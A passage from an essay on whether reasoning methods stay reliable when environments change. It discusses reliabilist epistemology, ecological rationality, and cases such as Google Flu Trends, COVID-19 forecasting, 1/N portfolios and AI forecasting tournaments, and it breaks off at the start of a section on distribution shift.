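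Dusi also objects to the comparative definition of ecological rationality, because a method that is right 30% of the time meets it if the rival is right 20% of the time. Dusi thinks nobody would call such a method rational, and suggests also requiring fairly high accuracy, presumably well above one half. The example is less clear-cut when there are many possible answers. If a patient might have any of ten equally common diseases, a doctor who names the right one 30% of the time does three times as well as chance, and the patient should prefer that doctor to one who is right 20% of the time. A reliabilist can accept this and add that the doctor should act on the diagnosis without believing it. Likewise, the best available method in a new environment may be accurate enough to justify acting on its answers but not believing them.

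### Adding the environment to the theory

Some reliabilists already judge a process such as perception only by its success in normal conditions, which exclude deceiving demons. They proposed this limit in response to imagined victims of such a demon, whose perceptual beliefs are false but seem as justified as anyone's. The limit also rules out some lucky successes. In a case that Dusi adapts from Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, a man reads the room temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. His beliefs about the temperature are all true but not rational, because reading a broken thermometer is unreliable in normal conditions.

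Beddor and Pavese take normal conditions to be those that people would consider fair for the task. Dusi argues that fairness cannot explain why the results of the take-the-best heuristic vary. The task is no fairer when the cue weights fall off steeply than when they are similar, and nobody has tampered with anything in either case. Dusi therefore keeps the normality condition and adds the environment as a parameter. Under the resulting principle, normal environment reliability, a way of reasoning is rational in an environment E exactly when it is "reliable in environment E under normal conditions", meaning that it usually produces true rather than false beliefs there. A belief is rational in E if and only if it comes from such a process.

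The parameter picks out features of the task that help or hinder the process, such as how steeply the weights fall, while the normality condition excludes interference with the process. Dusi illustrates the difference by imagining a user of take-the-best whose guardian angel makes every prediction come true. The user gains a run of true beliefs, but they are rational only where take-the-best would be reliable without the angel.

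However, Dusi goes too far in calling take-the-best unreliable wherever less important cues can together outweigh a more important one. The rule was right 96% of the time in one such environment, with the weights 4, 3, 2, and 71% of the time with the weights 1, 2, 4, where tallying did better. Whether a method does better or worse than a rival does not determine whether it is reliable, so someone who enters a new environment may still be able to rely on the old method even if it is no longer the best.

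### An environment that nobody has met

Dusi does not discuss unprecedented environments, so applying the principle to one goes beyond the paper. Suppose a forecaster learned take-the-best in an environment where the cue weights were 4, 2 and 1. The most important cue then reverses, changing the weights to −4, 2 and 1, and the forecaster makes a first prediction before seeing any new results. The table shows whether the process counts as reliable under different choices of E, if a reliable process must be right at least 60% of the time.

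| Environment used as E | Accuracy of take-the-best | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forecaster learned the method | 100% | Yes |
| Where the forecaster now uses it | 43% | No |
| Both, with equal numbers of cases | 71% | Yes |
| Both, with nine new cases for each old one | 49% | No |

The forecaster has evidence only about the environment in which the learning took place. But if reliability were always judged by that environment, no later change could affect a method's rating, and people could go on trusting the method however often it failed. Judging the method across both the old and new environments suits someone who expects to meet both kinds of case, but the rating then depends on the mix, and nobody knows beforehand how many new cases there will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) draws a related distinction between global reliability,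 which concerns all or many uses of a process, and local reliability, which concerns the situation at hand.

The environment of use seems the right choice if the question is how likely this prediction is to be true. Dusi's wording also suggests this choice, since Dusi judges beliefs in the context that produced them. But Dusi adds that the person making the assessment should draw on knowledge of where a method performs well or badly, and nobody has that knowledge yet for a new environment. The forecaster can learn from the principle what to find out, but not how to find it out.

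The normality condition is also a problem, because a drastic change could count as an abnormal condition instead of a new environment. Dusi calls conditions normal when nothing has altered the reliability of the processes a person could use. On a literal reading, the forecaster's conditions were abnormal because the reversal of the cue altered the method's reliability, so the forecaster's failures would not count against the method. Dusi evidently has demons and angels in mind, but normal conditions are hard to tell from abnormal ones when people do the interfering. Goldman once suggested judging processes in an environment free from any "purposeful arrangement of the world" to match or contradict people's beliefs. Firms that advertise to shoppers who trust familiar brands are arranging the world in this way. If that makes conditions abnormal, a method's reliability in normal conditions is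 of little use to a shopper.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes a more precise account, on which conditions are normal for a process when it can fulfil its function. The function depends on why the process exists. People have eyes, for example, because eyes let them form accurate pictures of nearby objects. If the account were extended to learned habits, it would favour the environment where the habit was learned, since people keep a habit because it worked there. Almost any radically new environment would then be abnormal. That classification might be a fair basis for deciding whether to blame a forecaster for a mistake, but not for deciding how far to trust the next forecast.

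### How finely to describe an environment

Even if a reasoner's reliability is judged in the environment where the reasoning is used, that environment can be described in different ways. Suppose someone has made 200 technology forecasts, and 150 (75%) were right. Of the 40 about AI, 22 (55%) were right. Of the five about AI that does research, one (20%) was right. None was about AI that runs a whole laboratory, so there is no score for that description. The next forecast about AI that does research is also an AI forecast and a technology forecast, so all three scores are correct records of how the person has done on forecasts of its kind.

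A single case belongs to many classes, and the event in question has a different frequency in each. Probability theorists call this the reference-class problem. Conee and Feldman (1998) raised a version of it, the generality problem, against reliabilists. When Smith looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house, the belief comes from vision, but also from perception, from vision in good light and, as Beddor adds, from vision on a Tuesday afternoon. These process types can differ in reliability. Goldman had already noted that a type with only one instance is either always right or always wrong.

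Beddor reviews several attempts to find the right type. One appeals to how people ordinarily classify processes. The philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up, people's ratings of the processes' reliability correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how justified the beliefs were. Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He takes the relevant type to be the mental algorithm together with the psychological variables that affect how it runs, such as attention.

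Both proposals classify processes, not environments. In the 28-pair example, the accuracy of take-the-best varies widely across the four worlds, even though the algorithm is the same and nothing in the reasoner's mind needs to differ. Even if Lyons has solved the generality problem, people still have to choose an environment. Ordinary language may not help much with that choice, because people have had little time to settle on categories for kinds of AI progress, whereas they have long agreed on words for seeing and remembering.

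Ecological rationality suggests that it is better to start by classifying environments according to the features that affect a method's success. For take-the-best, these include the direction and order of the cues. If these are the same for steam engines and for AI that does research, both belong to one kind of environment for someone using take-the-best, however different the machines look. They belong to two kinds if the main cue points the opposite way for AI, even though both are called "technology".

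Dividing environments by whatever affects a method's success needs a limit, because the feature of a case that matters most is whether the method gets it right. In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson prove that James Beebe's proposal to choose types of process by statistical relevance either gives no definite answer or counts the process behind a belief as reliable exactly when the belief is true. Dividing environments without a limit carries the same risk. One could allow only features that someone can state before the outcome is known, but in a new environment people may need to see outcomes before they can tell which of those features matter.

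Narrow classes also contain few cases. A forecaster who is right about AI 55% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting at most one of five forecasts right. So the score of 20% may reflect bad luck, while the score of 75% is more stable but mostly comes from cases unlike the next one. This is much like the trade-off between bias and variance. A compromise between the classes can reduce the total error, but there are still few cases like the next one.

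In *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, Tolly defends Michael Bishop and Juan Comesaña, who reply that rival theories of justification face the problem too. If they are right, the problem is no reason to abandon reliabilism. This defends the theory well, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a forecaster with scores of 75% and 20%.

### Which results count, and when

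Which environment counts also depends partly on how long we take the reasoning process to be. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that one belief may be the end of several overlapping processes, which differ in length and reliability. A forecast, for example, ends both the short process of applying a rule to today's cues and the longer process of learning that rule from past cases and then applying it. The short process takes place entirely in the new environment, but the longer one began in the old environment.

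In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) asks which of a process's results determine whether it is reliable at a given time. Storm forecasting, for example, has improved with better instruments and could get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Frise calls this question the temporality problem and distinguishes it from the generality problem, though both appear to be versions of the reference-class problem. People could agree that the relevant process is vision in good light and still disagree about whether its results in the distant past or future count.

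Frise considers five possible answers. To see how they differ, suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 forecasts before a change and 60 of 200 after it, with the successes spread evenly within each period, and nobody uses the rule again. If a reliable process must be right more than half the time, the verdicts on the first forecast after the change are as follows.

| Results that count | Share correct | Reliable? |
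|---|---|---|
| All results so far | 80% | Yes |
| The nearest 20 results on each side of the change | 55% | Yes |
| All results there will ever be | 47% | No |
| Every running total, each of which must pass | Falls from 80% to 47% | No |
| The results of one fixed period | 80% before the change, 30% after | Depends on the period |

If only the results so far count, the rule remains "reliable" for almost 150 forecasts after the change, although it gets 70% of them wrong. If the running total has to pass after every forecast, the rule was never reliable, even while it was right 80% of the time. And if later results count, nobody can check the verdict when it would be most useful.

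Frise rejects all five answers. People are confident that ordinary perceptual beliefs are justified. If reliabilism were true and future results counted, they could deduce without any investigation that most of humanity will not end up living in machines that feed it false experiences, but nobody can learn about the future that way. Similarly, a forecaster sure that their beliefs were justified could deduce that no disruptive change was coming. Frise also objects that one result can matter too much. In the example, a single forecast made about 150 rounds after the change would turn everything the rule produces from justified to unjustified.

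Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, answers that reliabilists can choose reasonable periods that defeat every version of the argument that has plausible premises. Tolly argues that the other versions need controversial premises or reopen older disputes. This may be enough to save reliabilism, since a theory of justification does not have to let people recognise justified beliefs when they form them. But when an environment has just changed, a period that ends today contains only results from the old environment, and one that extends into the future includes results that nobody has seen yet.

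### Being reliable and having grounds to think so

The statement that past fit guarantees nothing can mean that a method may fail in the new environment. It can also mean that the reasoner has no grounds for expecting the method to work there, which may be true even if it works perfectly. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both learned take-the-best with the weights 4, 2 and 1. The weights then change to 4, 3 and 2 in Ada's environment and to −4, 2 and 1 in Ben's. Neither has seen any results since or can tell which change has occurred. Ada will be right 96% of the time and Ben 43%.

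A reliabilist who looks only at accuracy in the environment of use considers Ada's predictions justified and Ben's unjustified, although both reason in the same way from the same information. Goldman accepts that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified, as when someone has forgotten the excellent evidence that first led to a belief. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if and only if the person's evidence supports it, and most of them count as ultimate evidence only what the person can access in their own mind. These evidentialists would therefore judge Ada and Ben alike. Some reliabilists reply that Ben is blameless but not justified. Beddor compares such a person to a driver who breaks the speed limit because the speedometer has failed without warning. The driver has an excuse but has still broken the limit.

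Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, which Beddor discusses, counts against calling Ada's new predictions rational. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. He has a hunch that the president is in New York and believes it. BonJour considers the belief irrational despite Norman's reliability. Dusi concedes that normal environment reliabilism has to count it as rational, because nothing about Norman's conditions seems abnormal. Ada is in a better position than Norman because she has a long record from another environment. Whether that record supports her new predictions depends on how similar the two environments are, which she doesn't know.

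Reliabilists can accept much of this criticism by allowing for defeat, the loss of justification when someone acquires contrary evidence. Goldman imagines that Jones has real memories of being seven, but his parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia then and that the memories are not genuine. Jones has every reason to trust his parents but ignores what they say. His memories are reliable, but he is not justified in believing them, because he could and should have considered his parents' testimony, and would then have stopped trusting the memories. Ada is in much the same position if she knows that her environment has changed in ways that may affect her cues and carries on as before, and so is Ben. Reliabilists and people who require grounds can then agree that neither forecaster is justified, even though Ada's method works.

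But an available doubt cannot be enough to defeat a belief's justification. In another of Beddor's cases, Harry sees a tree. He is very good at predicting what a sceptical philosopher would advise, and if he thought about it he would follow the advice and suspend judgement. He still seems justified in believing that the tree is there, because he has no good reason to consider the sceptic's advice. Every environment is new in some way, so a forecaster could always find a similar doubt. The doubt matters when there is reason to think that what is new affects something the forecasting method depends on.

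Requiring positive grounds for every belief would also be too demanding. Goldman points out that young children and animals have no beliefs about how their beliefs arise, yet some of their beliefs seem justified. The requirement could also lead to a regress, because grounds for trusting one method in a new environment come from another method, which someone could question in turn. Comesaña's hybrid theory requires only that a reliable process draw on some evidence. But Beddor notes that Norman's hunches might count as evidence, and Ada's and Ben's cues surely would. The most workable position seems to be that people may trust a method by default until they have reason to suspect a relevant change, and then need grounds to continue.

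These grounds need not be results from the new environment. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, describe a recent shift from asking which heuristics suit a given environment to asking how environments acquire their structure. For instance, people who don't know the probability of winning a prize often infer that a large prize is unlikely. This inference tends to be correct for horse races and lotteries because market pressure pushes prices towards those of a fair bet. Someone who understands this has a reason to use the same inference in a new market with similar competition, and to distrust it in one without such competition. The reason is only as good as the explanation, but unlike a record of past success alone, it bears on the new environment.

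### Strategies that work in many environments

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout evaluate reasoning strategies rather than single beliefs. Their view, strategic reliabilism, holds that people reason well when they use their limited mental resources efficiently, applying robustly reliable strategies to problems that matter. A strategy is robustly reliable if it is accurate across a wide range of environments. This standard seems to suit someone who does not know which environment comes next.

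The 28-pair example shows how much the result then depends on the range of worlds chosen. Across all four worlds, take-the-best and tallying each get 87 of 112 pairs right, or 78%. Without the world in which the main cue reverses, take-the-best gets 75 right and tallying gets 73. But if the more robust rule is the one that reaches 80% in more worlds, tallying is more robust with or without that world, because it reaches 80% in three worlds and take-the-best does so in two. Planners had the same difficulty when they could change which plan was best by splitting one future into three. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos recommend judging rationality over a wide range of task settings, including real-life ones, instead of a few special cases. This makes it harder to choose only settings that favour one method, but the sample still cannot include settings that do not exist yet.

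David Henderson and Terence Horgan, whose view Frise discusses, require reliability across the possible worlds that would give people the same experiences as our world does. Since Ada and Ben cannot tell their worlds apart, they would get the same verdict, as evidentialists think they should. Frise objects that such worlds vary so much in their pasts and futures that nobody has reason to think a given process does well in enough of them.

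Robust reliability has some value as evidence. Goldman observes that inferences from varied samples tend to be more accurate than inferences from narrow ones. A method that has stayed reliable through many kinds of change therefore deserves more trust in a new environment than one with an equally long record in a single stable environment. How much more depends on what changed. If the main cue kept its direction through ten upheavals, a method's success in all ten is no evidence of how it would perform if that cue reversed.

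## Whether simple rules have held up when conditions changed

Supporters of simple rules cite several cases in which one outperformed a complicated rival while conditions were changing. Such a win can have different causes. The rival may have had too little data to estimate its many parameters, as in the bias-variance argument, and would then have lost in a stable world too. The relation between cues and outcomes may have changed in a way that hurt the rival more. Or the rival may have been a poor example of a complex method, in which case a better one could have won. A win is also stronger evidence if people chose the rule before they knew the outcome, because afterwards they can easily find some simple rule that would have predicted it.

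### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But the model was fitted to data in which flu was rare in summer, and it underestimated the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the system overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. After two more updates, Google shut it down in 2015.

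Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the latest official figure, which is last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule doesn't use data from earlier years, so it adapted quickly when flu arrived in summer. It is also unaffected by news coverage that leads healthy people to search for flu online.

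The number of parameters does not seem to explain the result. A regression that also used only last week's figure but estimated two parameters did as well as the rule. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the official figures as first published, the regression was slightly better (0.24 against 0.27). Both methods used last week's official count, but Flu Trends did not.

A stronger rival would combine the searches with the official counts. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents such a method, which re-estimates its weights every week from the previous two years of data. The table divides each method's average error by the error from repeating last week's figure, so a number below 1 means the method was more accurate than that rule.

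| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | Swine flu, 2009 | Winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO (searches and flu figures) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Regression on the last three weeks' flu figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 |

ARGO's error was about a third lower than the simple rule's overall, and the gap was wider during the swine flu outbreak. Its estimates were too low when the outbreak began, but the model corrected for this the next week by shifting weight from past flu levels to search data. Flu Trends' good score for 2009 is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the score comes from a later version that Google may have fitted to those same weeks.

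Other researchers also found the searches useful when combined with recent flu figures. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) found that adding Flu Trends to a model based on past flu levels reduced its error by 16% to 53%. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected the system's estimates with the previous three weeks' data. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, the system's worst season.

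Both methods in this comparison were proposed with hindsight. Yang and colleagues designed ARGO years after the swine flu, although each of its estimates used only searches up to the week in question and official figures up to the week before. Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed their rule after Flu Trends had failed. The rule has nothing to tune, and forecasters have long used it as a benchmark, but it was not the only simple rule available. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts the same figure as a year earlier, which missed the swine flu and had an average error of 0.73, almost twice that of Flu Trends. Because flu is seasonal, someone who decided in 2007 to trust a simple rule could reasonably have picked that one.

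The economist Jennifer Castle argues in her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) that the rule of repeating the latest value won because it adapts, which is different from being simple. Always predicting the long-run average is at least as simple, but after a jump in the level it makes the same error every week, while repeating the latest value makes that error only once. Castle adds that the rule cannot keep up with an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double from 100 to 200 and then to 400, it predicts 200 for the third week.

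In their *Reply to commentaries* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest another simple rule, which predicts that the latest change will repeat and so would predict 300 in the example. On the flu data, accounting for trends reduced the average error only slightly. They also reply that adaptability is a property of a single model, whereas ecological rationality is about choosing a model for a situation. That is true, but it doesn't refute Castle's explanation of the flu result. Flu Trends relied on an old relation between searches and illness, the simple rule relied on recent data, and a complex model with recent data did better than both.

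### Repeating last week's count during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test because forecasters had to submit their predictions before the outcomes were known. From April 2020, research teams sent weekly predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the University of Massachusetts ran with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers added a baseline that always used the latest weekly count as its central forecast and set a range around it based on the size of earlier week-to-week changes. They scored each forecast on its whole range, favouring narrow ranges but penalising those that missed the outcome.

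Most complex models predicted COVID-19 deaths more accurately than the flat-line baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the baseline with 27 other models over 79 weeks, and 18 of them beat it. The best, an ensemble of the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline. The baseline was more competitive at short range, with 11 models beating it one week ahead and 19 beating it four weeks ahead, presumably because deaths have less time to move away from a flat line in one week.

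The baseline did much better at predicting cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat it at the level of states and territories. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues think this is partly because reported cases are an early signal of deaths, while the usual health data contain no similar signal of cases. This fits ecological rationality well, since the models had a reliable cue only for deaths, although the same pandemic was disrupting both tasks.

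Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline outscored most teams while cases were rising or falling, but only because its ranges were wider. Its central forecast was wrong in those periods, so its scores don't show that a flat forecast copes well with change. The teams' ranges were too narrow. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time. The relation between past and future cases kept changing with new variants and new behaviour, and the baseline scored better because it allowed for more uncertainty. A complex method can do the same, and the Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic.

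The Hub also tested a method close to meta-induction, weighting teams by their recent success, but the weighted ensemble did no better than the plain median of all forecasts. Lopez and colleagues suspect that the record was too short and that too many teams joined and left. The most accurate entry combined three machine-learning models, whose weights its makers set by hand each week based on the previous week's results. They stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been during that change.

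Later flu forecasts suggest that teams can get better at a new task. When the target became hospital admissions for flu, six models beat the organisers' baseline in 2021–22 and twelve did so in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. However, the second season may just have been easier to predict.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar choice between estimated weights and equal ones. The mean-variance method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s, selects the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. For N assets, the investor has to estimate N expected returns, N variances and N(N − 1)/2 covariances, which measure how the returns move together. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. With the 1/N rule, the investor divides the money equally among the assets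 without estimating any of these quantities.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models on seven data sets. Several of the models were extensions of the mean-variance method meant to reduce estimation error. The tests used data from after the period on which the models had been trained, and scored the portfolios by return relative to risk, the certain return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N, though some may have beaten it on some data sets.

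This result is mostly due to the small sample. DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that estimation error more than cancels the gain from optimal diversification. Using parameters that resemble the US stock market, they calculated that the mean-variance method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The calculation keeps the market's parameters fixed, so with 20 years of data the method would lose even if the market never changed. Change matters indirectly, because no market stays the same long enough to supply 500 years of comparable data.

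Newer methods have narrowed the gap with 1/N. Errors in estimating expected returns do the most damage, so many researchers now leave them out and estimate only variances and covariances, sometimes with more complex volatility models. Some of the resulting portfolios have beaten 1/N. Li, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Melbourne, kept the expected returns but corrected the mean-variance method, and reports that the corrected version did significantly better than 1/N on new data. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and found that 1/N was still hard to beat.

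1/N has no parameters, so nobody could have tuned it to the results. But an investor still has to choose how to list the assets. If one of ten funds covers energy, replacing it with separate funds for oil, gas and coal raises energy's share of the money from 10% to 25%. The city planners changed their decision in a similar way when they split one future into three.

### Bank capital before the 2008 crisis

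Equal weights also performed well in predicting which banks would fail in the 2008 financial crisis. A bank's capital absorbs its losses. Regulators had come to measure capital mainly against risk-weighted assets, where each asset counts in proportion to its estimated risk. The leverage ratio compares capital with all assets, weighting them equally.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, of which $60 billion are mortgage securities with a risk weight of 20% and $40 billion are ordinary loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0.2 × 60 + 40 = $52 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 7.7%, while its leverage ratio is 4%. If the securities turn out to be as risky as the loans, the leverage ratio was the better guide to the bank's safety.

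In the Bank of England paper *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2014) found that simple indicators such as the leverage ratio often predicted bank failures in the financial crisis better than more complex ones. They also built a fast-and-frugal tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them. It did about as well as logistic regression, the usual statistical tool, at classifying banks that neither method had been trained on.

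Small samples and a change in how risky some assets were probably both contributed. Aikman and colleagues say simple methods are most likely to outperform complex ones when there are few data for estimating a model, and large banks rarely fail. The risk weights also came from calmer years, before the crisis changed the riskiness of some assets. We can't tell from one crisis how much each factor mattered.

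Hindsight is a serious problem. The leverage ratio existed before 2008, but the researchers selected their indicators and built the tree afterwards, with advice from Bank of England economists who had watched the crisis. Testing the tree on banks held back from the original sample does not remove this advantage, because all the banks went through the same crisis. In the terms of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' reply, the test was out of sample but not out of population. The next crisis may also be different because regulators now use the leverage ratio. A bank can keep the ratio constant while replacing safe assets with risky ones, which makes the environment hostile in Stanovich's sense.

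Some simple rules existed before the outcomes used to test them. One is the nine-month cutoff that some managers used to identify lost customers. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that it misclassified 23% of customers at an airline and 17% at a clothing firm, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. The two did equally well at an online CD shop. The rule's wins were fair, but there is no sign that customers' habits changed much during the tests. Lichtman settled his thirteen "Keys to the White House" in 1984, and according to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, they correctly predicted every presidential election from then until their paper. In 2024, Lichtman used the keys to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump won.

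### Ignoring base rates when they keep changing

In these historical cases, several things changed at once. In *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, Todd and Goodie used a simulation to control what changed and how often. A base rate is how common an event is overall, such as the share of days on which it rains. Psychologists usually consider it an error to ignore base rates and judge only by a cue, such as dark clouds.

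Each simulated lifetime was a sequence of 10,000 events of two kinds, each preceded by a cue. The base rate was the probability that an event was of a given kind, and the cue's accuracy was the probability that it matched the event. Todd and Goodie drew both at random between 0 and 1, then redrew each at fixed intervals of between 10 and 5,000 events. Six intervals for the base rate and six for the accuracy gave 36 environments. The rules estimated both quantities from a memory in which an event's weight halved after 100 more events.

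With perfect knowledge, someone who uses only the cue is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, where q is the cue's accuracy, because they can predict the opposite when the cue is usually wrong. Averaged over all values of q, this is 75%. Always predicting the more common event also averages 75%. A Bayesian who knows both the cue's accuracy and how common each event is uses whichever rule is better at the time, and averages 83%. The other rows of the table give the simulation results.

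| | Bayesian, using both | Cue only | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (calculated) | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| All 36 environments | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| Base rate changes at least ten times as often | 74% | 72% | 59% |
| Cue accuracy changes at least ten times as often | 74% | 59% | 72% |

Ignoring the base rate never beat the Bayesian rule on average, but it came within two percentage points when base rates changed quickly, compared with a gap of eight under perfect knowledge. The Bayesian rule lost most of its advantage because rapid change left too few recent events to learn from, so its estimate of the base rate was usually out of date.

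Todd and Goodie wrote all the rules before running the simulation, so hindsight is not a concern, but their Bayesian rule could have been stronger. It used the same memory for base rates and cues. A Bayesian rule that gave old events less weight when estimating fast-changing base rates would probably do better. Long memories reduced accuracy for almost every rule. When both base rates and cues changed every 50 events, a small neural network that adjusted its weights after each event did best, which again suggests that adapting helps more than ignoring information.

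The table also shows that using only the cue is nearly as good as the Bayesian rule when the base rate keeps changing, but 15 points worse when the cue keeps changing. Todd and Goodie think that natural base rates usually change faster than cues do. Measles may be common one year and rare the next, but red spots remain a good sign of it. They expect the opposite where people create the cues, especially if the senders and receivers of a signal have conflicting interests, and also when someone enters a new, artificially constructed situation. A radically new social environment could well be like this, in which case base rates would be the safer guide.

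### Where complex methods overtook simple ones

Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions were once the best general evidence for simple methods. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon showed that simple methods predicted 111 economic and other time series better than complex ones did. Statisticians were sceptical, so Makridakis invited them to enter their own methods in later contests, and for many years the results were similar. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex models had 27% more error on average.

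The fourth competition, which covered 100,000 series and 61 methods, had a different result. Castle points out that the winner was a highly complex model. Slawek Smyl built it by combining exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent values the most weight, with a recurrent neural network. In the fifth competition, in 2020, entrants forecast sales of Walmart products, and machine-learning methods took the leading places.

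The bias-variance argument helps to explain the reversal. A single monthly series may contain only a few dozen values, too few for a neural network. Smyl's model learned some of its parameters from many series at once, which gave it a larger sample. The smoothing part still adjusted to each series separately and gave most weight to the latest values. The competitors had to submit forecasts without seeing the outcomes, so hindsight can't explain their success. But sales and similar series mostly continue familiar patterns, so a supporter of simple rules could say that the competition took place in the stable conditions where complex methods are expected to win.

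That answer is harder to give for world events. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a given date. Other questions cover AI, health, science and geopolitics. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. AFP reported in October 2026, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had taken the top two places the month before.

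Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a similar result from a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws the same conclusion from another set of questions, comparing models with people selected for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

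### What is left of the stable-world principle

If Gigerenzer's stable-world principle implies that complex algorithms should do badly at forecasting elections, wars and company decisions, it is now wrong. The flu results also count against it, because Gigerenzer gives the spread of a virus as an example of an unstable situation, and ARGO forecast flu better than the one-number rule, even during the swine flu.

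Defenders can fairly object that the tournaments compared AI with people, and that professional forecasters do not use a single simple rule. A proper test would compare the bots with a rule such as "expect no change". The closest available test uses ForecastBench questions that have a prediction-market price, where the simple rule is to copy that price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. The rule did impressively well with no effort, but a market price summarises the judgements of many traders, some of whom have analysed the question in detail, so copying works only if some people do not copy.

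Another possible reply is that most of these questions are more stable than they look. They have clear conditions for what counts as a yes, they usually resolve within months, and in most months the world does not change much. That may be true, but if people call an environment stable whenever a complex method succeeds in it, no result could count against the principle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues want researchers to map which models do best in which situations. To test the principle with such a map, researchers would have to classify the situations before seeing which models did best. One old comparison that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite comes closer to this. William Sherden found that economists forecast stable quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, volatile ones such as interest rates worse, and economic growth about equally well.

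Defenders could also give up the link with simplicity and keep the rest. The bots can look up the latest news before they answer, ARGO re-estimated its weights every week, and Smyl's model gave extra weight to recent values. Repeating last week's figure also succeeded because it relied on recent data. The revised principle would be that old data lose their value when conditions change, so methods should rely on recent data and allow for large errors. Simple rules would still be a good choice when recent data are scarce, or when people need to understand a forecast and check it quickly. Most of the evidence in this section supports this version, but it offers much less guidance on what to do before any new data arrive.

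The tournaments test forecasters on hundreds of small changes, each of which leaves most of the world as it was, and forecasters keep receiving new results. The tournaments therefore don't show how well forecasts hold up after a large change. The 2009 swine flu was a larger change, and even ARGO underestimated it in the first week, before new figures could correct the estimate.

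## Whether distribution shift in machine learning is the same problem

Machine-learning models can also fail when conditions change, as ARGO did in the first week of the swine flu. Researchers have proved theorems about how large the errors from distribution shift can be and what no learner can guarantee. If people in a new environment face the same problem, the limits in those theorems also apply to what people can know about that environment.

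### Changed inputs and changed relations

Let x stand for what a predictor observes, such as the cues for two companies, and y for the outcome, such as which company is more creditworthy. A joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

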